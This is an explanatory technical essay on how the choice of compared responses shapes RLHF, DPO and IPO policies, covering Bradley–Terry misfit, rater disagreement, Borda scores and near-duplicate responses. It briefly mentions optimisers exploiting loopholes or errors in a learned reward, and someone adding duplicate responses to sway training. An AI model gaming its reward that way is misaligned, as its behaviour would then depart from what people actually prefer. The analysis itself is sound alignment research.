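# How the choice of training comparisons shapes RLHF policies, and why continued optimisation collapses them onto few modes

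## From pairwise comparisons to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system on people's judgements of its behaviour, instead of on a score that an engineer defined in advance. For language models, these judgements are usually comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers apply RLHF to a model that already writes fluent text so that it more often produces responses people like.

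Writing a reward function by hand is difficult because success in most tasks is hard to define formally, and a learner that optimises a badly written reward tends to find its loopholes. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace the method, which predates the chatbots that made it famous, to two 2011 papers, one by Akrour and colleagues and one by Cheng and colleagues. Both proposed that a learner infer its objective from qualitative judgements, such as that one behaviour was better than another, instead of the numerical rewards used in earlier systems. The name RLHF came into use about ten years later.

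*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the approach to large pretrained language models. The researchers first asked raters for absolute scores, but people could not make fine distinctions consistently, and tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful. They therefore had raters pick the best of four texts. People still disagreed a great deal. When the researchers labelled sets of four themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice, and on judgements of sentiment they matched their hired raters only 38% of the time. Any mathematical account of these preferences therefore has to treat "this response is better than that one" as holding with some probability.

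Most later work copies OpenAI's version. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps, with 40 contractors as raters.

1. Contractors wrote example responses, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, on about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers fitted a reward model to these rankings, which is to say a second network that takes a single response and returns a score.
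3. The researchers trained the model from step 1 to produce responses with high scores, using a reinforcement learning algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO), on about 31,000 prompts and with no further human labels.

This procedure worked well enough to become the model for later work in the field. Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Developers can also repeat steps 2 and 3, collecting new comparisons on the latest model. Ouyang and colleagues did a little of this, but most of their comparisons were between outputs from models that had been through only step 1.

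### Policies, comparisons and preference probabilities

For a fixed prompt, a policy π is the model viewed as a probability distribution over possible responses, where π(y) is the probability that the model produces response y. The reference policy, π_ref, is usually the model after step 1.

The responses that raters see also come from a distribution, which we call the comparison distribution, μ. We assume that both members of a pair are drawn from it independently, so the pair (y, y′) has probability μ(y)·μ(y′). In the textbook pipeline, μ and π_ref are the same, since the model from step 1 writes the responses that raters compare. In practice they often differ. For example, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, ran one of their experiments on a public set of 170,000 dialogues in which an unidentified language model had written both members of every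 pair.

Write p(y ≻ y′) for the probability that a rater prefers y to y′. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, read it as the chance that a randomly chosen person would prefer y, so a value of 0.6 can mean that six people in ten reliably like y better. These probabilities make up a square table with one row and one column for each response. The two entries for a pair add up to 1, and every response meets itself at one half. From the table and μ together one can compute the win rate of a response against μ, its average chance of beating an opponent from the comparison distribution:

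win rate(y) = Σ μ(y′) · p(y ≻ y′), summed over all responses y′.

### Fitting a reward model

Nobody can collect the whole table. A hundred candidate responses already make 4,950 pairs, and a language model can produce vastly more than a hundred. The usual shortcut is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which gives each response a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, sets out two equivalent forms. In the first, each response has a positive strength s(y), and it beats a rival in proportion to its share of their combined strength. In the second, which machine-learning papers prefer, the score r(y) is the logarithm of the strength:

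p(y ≻ y′) = s(y) / (s(y) + s(y′)) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Munos and colleagues compare the reward to a chess player's Elo rating, which works in the same way. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged.

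The Bradley–Terry model makes a strong assumption about preferences. It sets the odds that y beats y′ to e raised to the power r(y) − r(y′), so odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. Real raters' preferences need not follow this rule.

To build the reward model, developers typically take the language model from step 1 and add a layer that outputs one number. They then adjust the network to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. With y_w for the response that the rater preferred and y_l for the other, this means minimising

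L(r) = − average of log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l))

over the comparisons collected. Each comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, and the adjustment is largest where the current scores have the pair the wrong way round. If raters' true preferences do have the Bradley–Terry form, the fitted probabilities converge on the true ones as data accumulate, as Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, note. If they do not, the scores are a compromise, and the terms of the compromise depend on μ.

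### The penalised objective and its optimum

Training the policy to maximise r alone goes wrong. The reward model is accurate, at best, on responses like those it was fitted to, and an optimiser left to itself will find others that score highly by mistake. The standard remedy, in the papers of 2019 and still in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to charge the policy for moving away from the reference policy. The charge is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

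KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

This is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the reference policy spreads its probability evenly over three responses. A policy that gives them 80%, 10% and 10% has a divergence of 0.46, and one that always gives the same response has a divergence of log 3, about 1.10. The divergence is infinite if π can produce a response that π_ref cannot.

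Entropy, H(π) = − Σ π(y) · log π(y), measures how spread out a policy is. It is zero if the policy always gives the same response, and at most log K if there are K possible responses, when all are equally likely. With a uniform reference policy, the KL divergence is log K − H(π), so the penalty directly favours higher entropy. Ziegler and colleagues list this "entropy bonus" as one purpose of the penalty, along with keeping the policy where the reward model is valid. Rafailov and colleagues also say the penalty prevents mode collapse, the loss of acceptable kinds of response as probability concentrates on a few.

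With τ for the weight of the penalty, the policy should maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − τ · KL(π‖π_ref).

This problem has an exact solution:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ).

The number Z only makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why the solution is right, call it π_opt and gather the terms of J under one logarithm:

J(π) = − τ · Σ π(y) · log[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ)) ]

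= τ · log Z − τ · KL(π‖π_opt).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt is the unique maximiser.

The optimum is thus the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by τ. A large τ leaves the reference policy almost unchanged; as τ shrinks towards zero, all the probability moves to the response with the highest reward. Rafailov and colleagues used a τ of 0.5 for summarisation and 0.1 for their other tasks. A one-point lead in reward multiplies a response's probability relative to its rival by about 7 when τ is 0.5 and by about 22,000 when τ is 0.1.

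Training may not reach the policy the formula describes. Nobody can sample from π_opt directly, because Z is a sum over every possible response. Developers instead use PPO or a similar algorithm. They sample responses from the current policy, add the reward at the end of each response, subtract the penalty at each token (a word or a piece of one), and adjust the policy slightly towards responses that scored well. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same τ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference policy, and in some experiments they had to adjust τ during training to reach a chosen divergence.

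### Two ways round the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. Turn the formula round and the reward becomes a function of the policy: r(y) = τ · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ · log Z. Bradley–Terry uses only differences in reward, so the intractable Z cancels, and one can put the policy straight into the loss for comparisons:

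− average of log σ( τ · log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − τ · log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] ).

DPO is ordinary supervised training on a fixed set of pairs, with no sampling from the policy during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this simplicity as the method's main attraction. In Rafailov and colleagues' test on summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 as judge preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. The gap is modest, and the models had at most 6 billion parameters. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' result is more useful for theory. They proved that DPO and RLHF with a separate reward model share an optimum even when the Bradley–Terry model is false, provided that both use the same comparisons and some finite set of scores fits those comparisons best. A poor fit therefore affects DPO in the same way as it affects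 the reward model.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues introduced, drops Bradley–Terry altogether and puts the win rate against μ where the reward used to be. The policy maximises its average win rate minus τ · KL(π‖π_ref), and by the same two lines of algebra the optimum is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(win rate(y)/τ),

where ∝ means "proportional to". Their motive was a weakness of DPO. If raters always prefer one response to another, no finite difference in Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce that, and the fitted policy abandons the loser however large τ is. In small datasets this happens all the time, since a pair that one person has judged once has a unanimous verdict. A win rate, by contrast, lies between 0 and 1. Take two responses, an even μ and an even reference policy, and let the first always win. The win rates are 3/4 and 1/4, and IPO gives the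 first response a probability of σ(1/(2τ)): 62% at τ = 1 and over 99% at τ = 0.1, while DPO gives it 100% at both. In practice IPO needs no estimate of the win rates either. It trains the policy on pairs, pushing the difference between log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] and log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] towards 1/(2τ) by least squares, and with pairs drawn independently from μ this has the same minimum. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, built their analysis on IPO because its closed form keeps the parts played by μ and π_ref separate, so that one can vary either of them alone.

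### Three answers to one prompt

A small example with one prompt and three possible answers, A, B and C, shows most of what can happen. Each entry in the table is the percentage of the time that raters prefer the row's answer to the column's.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| **B** | 40 | 50 | 95 |
| **C** | 40 | 5 | 50 |

A wins every pairing, which makes it the Condorcet winner in voting theory. No Bradley–Terry scores fit these numbers. The odds are 1.5 to 1 for A over B and 19 to 1 for B over C. Under the model, A would therefore have to beat C at 28.5 to 1, or about 97% of the time, but raters prefer A to C only 60% of the time.

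Suppose a developer can collect unlimited judgements of these answers, so that chance errors in the data vanish. Does the trained policy still depend on how often each answer was shown to raters, and under what conditions? If the developer keeps optimising against the learned signal, when and why does the policy's probability concentrate on a few kinds of answer, or on just one?

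## What a reward model learns when its assumptions fail

Suppose a developer keeps the reference policy and the KL weight fixed and changes only which responses raters compare. Under four premises, the fitted reward comes out the same every time, up to a constant:

1. Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with some true reward r*.
2. The reward model can give each response any score, whatever it gives the others.
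3. The compared pairs link all the responses, meaning that a chain of compared pairs leads from any response to any other.
4. The developer has unlimited judgements of the compared pairs.

The loss on a single pair is smallest when the fitted probability equals the true one. Normally, fitting one pair better means fitting another worse, and μ sets how much each pair counts. If a true reward r* exists, no compromise is needed, because r* minimises the loss on every pair at once. The third premise rules out other solutions, because odds multiply along a chain of comparisons and so fix the reward gap between any two responses, even if nobody compares them directly. Only a constant added to every response's reward remains free, and it cancels when Z normalises the policy. RLHF and DPO therefore end at the same policy whichever comparisons the developer showed to raters.

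Chen and colleagues call this invariance fragile because it depends so heavily on the first premise. It also doesn't hold for IPO, which averages preferences over μ even when Bradley–Terry is true, so μ changes how strongly IPO favours one response over another, though not their order. Take three responses with true rewards 2, 1 and 0. The first response's win rate exceeds the second's by 0.23 if μ sits almost entirely on those two, and by 0.15 if μ sits almost entirely on the third. At τ = 0.1 and with a uniform reference policy, IPO favours the first over the second by about 10 to 1 in the former case and 4.5 to 1 in the latter.

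When the first premise fails, the reward model's reward depends on μ, even if the other three premises hold.

### The fitted reward reproduces win rates

An appendix to Munos and colleagues' paper works out exactly what a misfitting reward model converges to. Consider the score of one response, z, and its comparisons with another response, y. Write σ for the current fitted probability that z wins and p for the true one. When z wins, the gradient of the loss pushes r(z) up by 1 − σ. When z loses, it pushes r(z) down by σ. The average push is

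p · (1 − σ) − (1 − p) · σ = p − σ.

Opponents turn up in proportion to μ, so the total push on r(z) is proportional to

μ(z) · Σ μ(y) · [p(z ≻ y) − σ(r(z) − r(y))].

At the minimum of the loss this is zero for every z that μ can produce, which gives

Σ μ(y) · σ(r(z) − r(y)) = Σ μ(y) · p(z ≻ y) = win rate(z).

The left side is a response's average win rate implied by the fitted scores, and the right side is its average win rate in the raters' judgements. The two are equal for every response, but the reward model can still predict the wrong win rate for every pair.

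It follows that the reward ranks responses by their win rates against μ. With the fitted scores held fixed, let g(t) = Σ μ(y) · σ(t − r(y)) be the win rate that a response with score t would have. Each response's reward is the value of t at which g equals its own win rate, and g always increases with t, so a higher win rate means a higher reward. The win rate alone does not determine the size of the reward, because g itself depends on μ.

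Munos and colleagues also prove that the fitted reward must depend on μ when the Bradley–Terry model misfits. Suppose the fitted scores get the pair y, y′ wrong under some μ. Halving the share of every response other than y′ and giving the freed probability to y′ makes the error on that pair count more in y's average and the errors that offset it count less. The old scores then no longer match y's win rate, so at least one difference in reward has to change. Given the other three premises and a μ that includes every response, the fitted reward is therefore independent of μ exactly when Bradley–Terry holds.

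### How the favourite flips

In the A/B/C example, let a, b and c be the shares of the three answers in μ. The win rates of A and B are

A: 0.5a + 0.6b + 0.6c

B: 0.4a + 0.5b + 0.95c

and A's lead over B is 0.1a + 0.1b − 0.35c. Since a + b = 1 − c, this equals 0.1 − 0.45c, which is positive exactly when c is below 2/9. C always comes last. So the favourite depends on one number, the share of the weakest answer among those that raters see.

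Two choices of μ on either side of 2/9 give the following results. The policies use an even reference policy and τ = 0.1.

| | μ = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | μ = (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Win rates of A, B, C | 56.7%, 61.7%, 31.7% | 55.5%, 50.0%, 25.3% |
| Fitted rewards of A, B, C | 1.13, 1.35, 0 | 1.35, 1.13, 0 |
| Fitted chance that A beats B (true: 60%) | 44% | 56% |
| Fitted chance that A beats C (true: 60%) | 76% | 79% |
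| Fitted chance that B beats C (true: 95%) | 79% | 76% |
| Trained policy | B 90%, A 10% | A 91%, B 9% |

The rewards are numerical solutions to the win-rate equations and can be checked by substitution. Under the even μ, they imply that A beats itself with probability 0.5, B with probability σ(1.13 − 1.35) = 0.445, and C with probability σ(1.13) = 0.756. Their average is 0.567, which is A's true win rate.

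The developer's only change between the two columns was to show C less often in the second. The raters are the same, and neither column contains any sampling error. Excluding draws that pair an answer with itself, each pair makes up a third of the comparisons under the even μ. Under the second μ, A against B makes up 69% and each of the other pairs about 15%. Raters shown one response from each policy would choose the second policy's about 58% of the time.

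With three answers, the win-rate equations make the error on each pair proportional to the share of the answer outside that pair, so the model fits the most frequently compared pairs best. Under the even μ, all three errors are 15.6 percentage points. Under the second μ, C is rare, so the error on A against B shrinks to 4.3 points, while the other two grow to 19.5. As C's share falls towards zero, A's lead over B in reward approaches log 1.5, or 0.41, which matches the 60% preference. If nearly every answer shown is C, B leads A by about 2.54, because B beats C 19 to 1 and A beats C only 1.5 to 1.

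Either policy is defensible. B is safer when many of the competing answers are bad, while a majority prefers A to each alternative. But the developer may never have meant to choose between these goals. The choice resulted from the training comparisons, perhaps because an early model produced many answers like C.

The response IPO favours also changes with μ, but the probabilities shift less because IPO puts the win rates themselves into the exponent. With the same τ, it gives B a probability of 60% under the even μ and A a probability of 62% under the other.

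### Which orderings survive a change of comparisons

Chen and colleagues use voting theory to examine whether a developer could adopt some μ for IPO once and for all. They fix an even reference policy and ask whether better responses receive higher probability, under three definitions of "better". The first requires a Condorcet winner, if one exists, to receive more probability than any other response. The second extends this to tables without such a winner. It uses the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat every response outside it, and requires every member to receive more probability than every non-member. The third applies when the majority preferences are transitive, meaning they form a consistent order from best to worst, and requires the probabilities to follow that order.

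No fixed μ satisfies any of the three for every table. The proof constructs a counterexample for whatever μ the developer picks. Let the Condorcet winner beat each of two rivals with probability 1/2 + c/4, where c is the third answer's share of μ, and let the second answer beat the third with probability 1 − c/4. The second answer then always has a higher win rate than the Condorcet winner. For the earlier μ of (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), which put A on top, these formulas give preferences of 52.5%, 52.5% and 97.5%. The Condorcet winner again loses its lead, with a win rate of 51.4% against the second answer's 53.6%.

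A μ chosen to suit the preference table can do better. If μ puts nearly all its weight on the Condorcet winner, the winner's win rate is close to one half, since it mostly meets itself, and every other response's is below one half, since it mostly loses. Giving the other responses a little weight keeps them all in the comparisons without changing the result. Similarly, when the Smith set has several members, there is a mixture of them that each member beats at least half the time and that every response outside the set loses to on average. Chen and colleagues point out that such a μ is plausible, because good models produce preferred responses more often. But a developer would need to know much of the preference table before choosing which comparisons to collect, and Chen and colleagues leave open how to estimate it.

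Getting the whole order right is harder. Chen and colleagues construct transitive tables in which the best response can rank anywhere except last, depending on μ. The best response beats every other response by a small margin, while each of the others beats those below it by a large margin. If μ concentrates on a response far down the order, all the responses that beat it by a large margin rank above the best response, which beats it only narrowly.

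They also show that for some transitive tables, the reward model ranks the answers in the wrong order under every μ. The following table is an example, with the answers listed from best to worst.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 50 | 60 | 75 | 60 |
| **2** | 40 | 50 | 90 | 75 |
| **3** | 25 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| **4** | 40 | 25 | 40 | 50 |

Answer 1 has a higher win rate than answer 2 only if the two together make up more than 60% of μ, and answer 3 has a higher win rate than answer 4 only if the same is true of those two. No μ can satisfy both conditions, so at least one of the two adjacent pairs is always reversed or tied.

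One class of tables escapes all this. A transitive table is strongly transitive if, whenever i ranks above j and j above k,

p(i ≻ k) ≥ the larger of p(i ≻ j) and p(j ≻ k).

Strong transitivity means that preferences never weaken as the distance in rank grows. A higher-ranked response then does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent, so its average win rate is at least as high however μ weights the opponents. Chen and colleagues use this to prove that IPO never misorders a strongly transitive table. Every Bradley–Terry table is strongly transitive, but the A/B/C table is not, because A would have to beat C at least 95% of the time.

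Because a fitted Bradley–Terry reward ranks responses by the same win rates, these results about order carry over to RLHF and DPO wherever a finite fit exists, but they don't guarantee the size of the reward gaps. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C 60% of the time each. The table is strongly transitive, but no Bradley–Terry scores fit it, since the model would require A to beat C 69% of the time. A always ranks first, but its lead over B grows from 0.27 under an even μ towards 0.41 as C disappears from the comparisons. At τ = 0.1, those leads mean odds of about 15 to 1 and 58 to 1.

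IPO still has two modest guarantees under any μ. If raters come to prefer one response to another more strongly and nothing else changes, the policy's probability of the first relative to the second never falls. If two choices of μ lead to the same policy, any mixture of them does too, so pooling the two datasets doesn't change the policy.

### How often preferences break the model

A table can violate Bradley–Terry without containing a cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Most of the evidence concerns cycles, which are only one kind of violation. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives two causes of violations: people weigh different attributes in different comparisons, which can produce cycles, and raters differ from one another.

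Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, studies one of the least demanding transitivity conditions, which requires that if i beats j at least half the time and j beats k at least half the time, then i beats k at least half the time. Bradley–Terry implies this condition, as does any model that gives each item a single score and makes the higher-scoring item the favourite. Yet researchers have reported violations since Amos Tversky's psychological experiments of 1969, and more recently in e-sports. The usual tests assume transitivity by default and look for evidence against it. Toyoda notes that such a test may find no violation because there is too little data, and proposes a test that assumes intransitivity by default.

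A positive answer from that test needs a lot of data. The simulations use between 100 and 900 judgements of every pair, and the theory assumes that every pair is judged equally often. Preference datasets for language models instead cover many prompts, often with a single judgement per pair. Some also hide cycles because contractors rank several outputs at once, as in the InstructGPT project. Such a ranking cannot contain a cycle, even if separate comparisons by the same person would.

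Passing the test would not be enough, since the A/B/C table comfortably meets the weak condition and still flips. A few dozen judgements of each pair would expose the problem, because A beats C far less often than Bradley–Terry predicts from the other two pairs.

The most thorough recent measurement is *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026), in which seven open-weight language models chose between every pair of 50 items on each of four tasks. Two tasks had factual answers (which city is larger, which isotope has the longer half-life) and two did not (which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit). The researchers repeated each question in both orders and four wordings. They then measured how far the choices fell short of strong transitivity, and compared the shortfall with what chance would produce if each item had a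 single score with independent noise. They rejected the single-score account in nearly all cases, and within a fixed wording and order the violations remained significant at the 1% level for every model and task. For example, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

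The measure may miss violations because it first sorts items by their average win rate. In the A/B/C table with equal numbers of comparisons, for example, B has the higher average and the calculated shortfall is zero.

Two things limit what this implies for RLHF. First, the choices were made by language models picking between cities or accident victims, so the results bear most directly on pipelines where a model stands in for human raters. Second, a violation can be statistically certain but small. When Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of several Bradley–Terry orderings to each set of choices, one ordering carried essentially all the weight for Gemma 3 12B on three of the four tasks. Fitting human answers to the accident dilemmas took the equivalent of about 2.6 orderings, but those answers pool many people and also concern dilemmas, not written responses.

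Statistics built from preference datasets need similar care. Chen and colleagues took responses from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people score each response on several attributes, and constructed preference tables for groups of four. After filtering, they had 118 tables with cycles and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. Tables that are transitive but not strongly so, like A/B/C, belong to neither group. These counts don't estimate how often people's preferences are cyclic, because the researchers picked an attribute at random for each pair and used the logistic function to convert the difference in scores into a probability. If they had used the same attribute for every pair in a table, the table would have fitted Bradley–Terry perfectly.

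Bradley–Terry can represent a tie by giving both responses the same reward, though near-ties are sometimes also counted as violations of the model. A tie violates it only if the two responses fare differently against a third. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two responses have equal scores in about 17% of pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset annotated with the help of language models, and argues incorrectly that Bradley–Terry cannot capture such pairs.

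Preferences are therefore very unlikely to fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but these studies don't show how large the misfit is when human raters compare a language model's responses.

### Whether the error matters in practice

Reward models work well enough to improve a policy. In Munos and colleagues' summarisation experiment, the judge, a large language model, preferred the output of ordinary RLHF to that of the starting model 99% of the time. This is what we would expect if most of the gain comes from abandoning responses that lose to almost any alternative. In the A/B/C example, too, both choices of μ push C's probability to practically nothing, and they differ only in how they treat A and B.

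Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, split the gap between the trained policy's expected true reward and the best achievable into three parts. The first comes from misspecification, either because preferences do not follow the assumed model or because the reward network cannot represent the true reward. More data of the same kind will never remove this part. The second comes from the variance of the estimates and shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of comparisons. The third shrinks faster still.

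Their method trains a second, more flexible preference model and uses it to steady the estimates of the ordinary reward model. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, judges favoured its responses over those of baseline methods 77–81% of the time. By Ye and colleagues' theorem, the first part of the shortfall is the same with and without the method, so the gain should come from lower variance and does not measure the loss from assuming Bradley–Terry. The large improvement still hints that the reward model was misspecified, because in theory the reduction in variance vanishes in large samples if the model is correctly specified. The result does not show whether the cause was intransitive preferences or a reward network that was too simple.

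To settle the matter, researchers would need to collect human comparisons of the same responses under two different μ, train on each set, and have people compare the results. None of these studies does this. Based on the arithmetic, we should expect trouble among good responses with similar win rates when they differ in by how much they beat the weak ones and when τ is small.

A developer can roughly test whether comparisons involving weak responses affect how the reward model ranks strong ones, without buying new labels. The developer gives those comparisons less weight, refits the model, and checks whether the order of the strong responses changes more than it does when the model is refitted on random subsamples.

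## Raters who disagree: Borda scores, duplicates and average benefit

The A/B/C table can arise even if every rater is consistent. Suppose 60% of raters rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 5% rank them C, B, A. Choosing raters at random then gives exactly the percentages in the table. If each rater's own rewards for the answers are at least 7 points apart, each rater also follows the Bradley–Terry model and contradicts their own ranking in fewer than one comparison in a thousand, so the misfit comes entirely from pooling their judgements.

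Milder disagreement has the same effect. Suppose half the raters value A 2 points above B and B 2 points above C, and the other half are indifferent. The first half prefer A to B 88% of the time and A to C 98% of the time, because the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows. The indifferent half stay at 50%. Overall, the raters prefer A to B 69% of the time, B to C 69% and A to C 74%, but Bradley–Terry would require 83% for the last pair. An average of logistic curves is not in general a logistic curve, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. So μ usually matters when raters disagree.

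### What the pooled reward measures

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model. This includes, most obviously, the rater's identity, but also the instructions the rater followed and facts only the rater could see. The fitted reward is one number per response, so it has to combine judgements from all these contexts.

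When raters disagree, the win-rate-matching condition implies that the reward model ranks responses by their win rates, averaged over both raters and opposing responses. Voting theorists call this average the Borda score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this ranking result for uniformly sampled pairs, and Shirali and colleagues extend it to any sampling distribution μ and to DPO.

A Borda score can disagree with average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose developer asks customers whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. To put numbers on it, let 80% of the raters be well off and rate an answer that mentions the grant 1 point below one that omits it, while the other 20% rate it 10 points higher. Mentioning the grant is then worth 0.8 · (−1) + 0.2 · 10 = 1.2 points on average. But the share of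 judgements in its favour is

0.8 · σ(−1) + 0.2 · σ(10) = 41.5%,

so the fitted reward puts it 0.34 points lower and the trained chatbot tends to leave it out. There are only two responses here, so Bradley–Terry fits perfectly and μ has no effect on the reward. The trouble is that a 10-point lead wins hardly more comparisons than a 5-point lead.

A better algorithm can't fix this with the same data. If everyone rated the answer 0.34 points lower, their judgements would be the same, but omitting the grant would be right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons, however many it has. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, add that the error in the average rewards can be arbitrarily large with just two raters and two responses.

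Asking the same person several times helps, but *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) shows that a fixed number of repeats isn't always enough. If each rater judges a pair d times, the answers determine only the first d moments of the distribution of individual preference probabilities (its mean, spread and so on). Two populations can share those moments and still have opposite rankings by average utility. Shirali and colleagues find that two judgements from each rater are enough for an approximate correction to DPO.

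Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda score and average utility rank responses in the same order if people's deviations from the average are independent draws from a well-behaved distribution that is the same for every response. The Pell Grant example does not meet this condition, because people disagree far more about one answer than about the other.

Average utility is also a debatable goal. Shirali and colleagues argue for it because Bradley–Terry determines each person's rewards only up to an added constant. Changing that constant can change the best option under a rule such as "maximise the reward of the worst-off group", but not under an average. However, averaging treats a point of reward as worth the same to everyone, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A Borda score limits how much any one person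 can contribute, but raters can gain by lying. Under an even μ in the A/B/C example, A's supporters could move A from second place to first by claiming to prefer C to B.

### How disagreement makes μ matter

With three responses the sampling comes back in. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups assign these rewards:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
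| **Group 1** | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| **Group 2** | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| **Average** | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average. It also beats response 1, but only by 50.2% to 49.8%, while response 1 beats response 3 more often than response 2 does (57% against 52%). If responses 1 and 2 are equally common in μ, DPO ranks response 1 above response 2 once response 3 makes up more than about 3.7% of μ. Raising response 3's share from 2% to 4% therefore changes DPO's top-ranked response from 2 to 1.

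The same paper shows how compromise answers can win. In its example, one group strongly favours long summaries, a second strongly favours short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda score, by only 0.3 percentage points. Shirali and colleagues found a similar result in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The option with the highest Borda score against a uniform μ was only the second or third choice of each group, and shifting a fifth of μ's probability changed the winner. They chose the question as an illustration, so the result shows that this can happen with real opinions, but not how often it does.

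Developers can also introduce hidden context. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, raters judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but a reward model trained on all the pairs gets no input indicating which criterion was used. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to extract harmful answers, each with one safe and one harmful response. The model trained on helpfulness alone scored the harmful response higher 52% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness alone 4%, and the one trained on both 25%.

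Their remedy is a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each response. A wide distribution indicates that raters or criteria conflict. Ranking responses by the bottom percentile of that distribution cut the 25% to 13% in the better of two versions, but accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68% to 66%. They scored existing responses and did not train a policy on the result.

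### Extra wordings of the same answer

Near-duplicates, or approximate clones, are responses that are close together under some measure of distance and that every rater values almost equally, such as two sentences that differ by a synonym. They give the developer little information about people's preferences, but they change μ.

Suppose a pool has two wordings of A, two of B and one of C, sampled uniformly. C makes up a fifth of μ, just below the 2/9 at which the favourite flips, and A leads B by 56% to 55%. Adding a second wording of C makes the three answers equally common, and B takes the lead, as it did under the even μ earlier. With a reference policy that is even over the three answers and τ = 0.1, the RLHF policy goes from about 60% A to 90% B, though no rater has changed their mind.

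Language models often write the responses that raters compare. These models repeat themselves, so a pool of responses can easily fill with variants of one answer. Someone could also add variants deliberately to influence the result.

Voting theorists have worried about this since Nicolaus Tideman introduced "independence of clones" in 1987, which requires that adding a copy of a candidate leave the winner unchanged. Borda's rule fails it. Procaccia and colleagues adapt the requirement to reward models. For any pool of responses and any tolerance δ, there must be a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one

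- changes no existing reward by more than δ, and
- gives the new response a reward within δ of its neighbour's.

This requirement applies only when the recorded preference frequencies equal the true ones, because extra data might otherwise justify changing the rewards. The standard reward model, fitted with a small penalty on large scores, does not meet the requirement.

They fix this by giving each response y a weight w(y), the fraction of the space of possible responses that lies closer to y than to any other response in the pool. Each comparison between y and y′ then counts in proportion to w(y) · w(y′). The resulting reward ranks responses by their win rates against w instead of μ.

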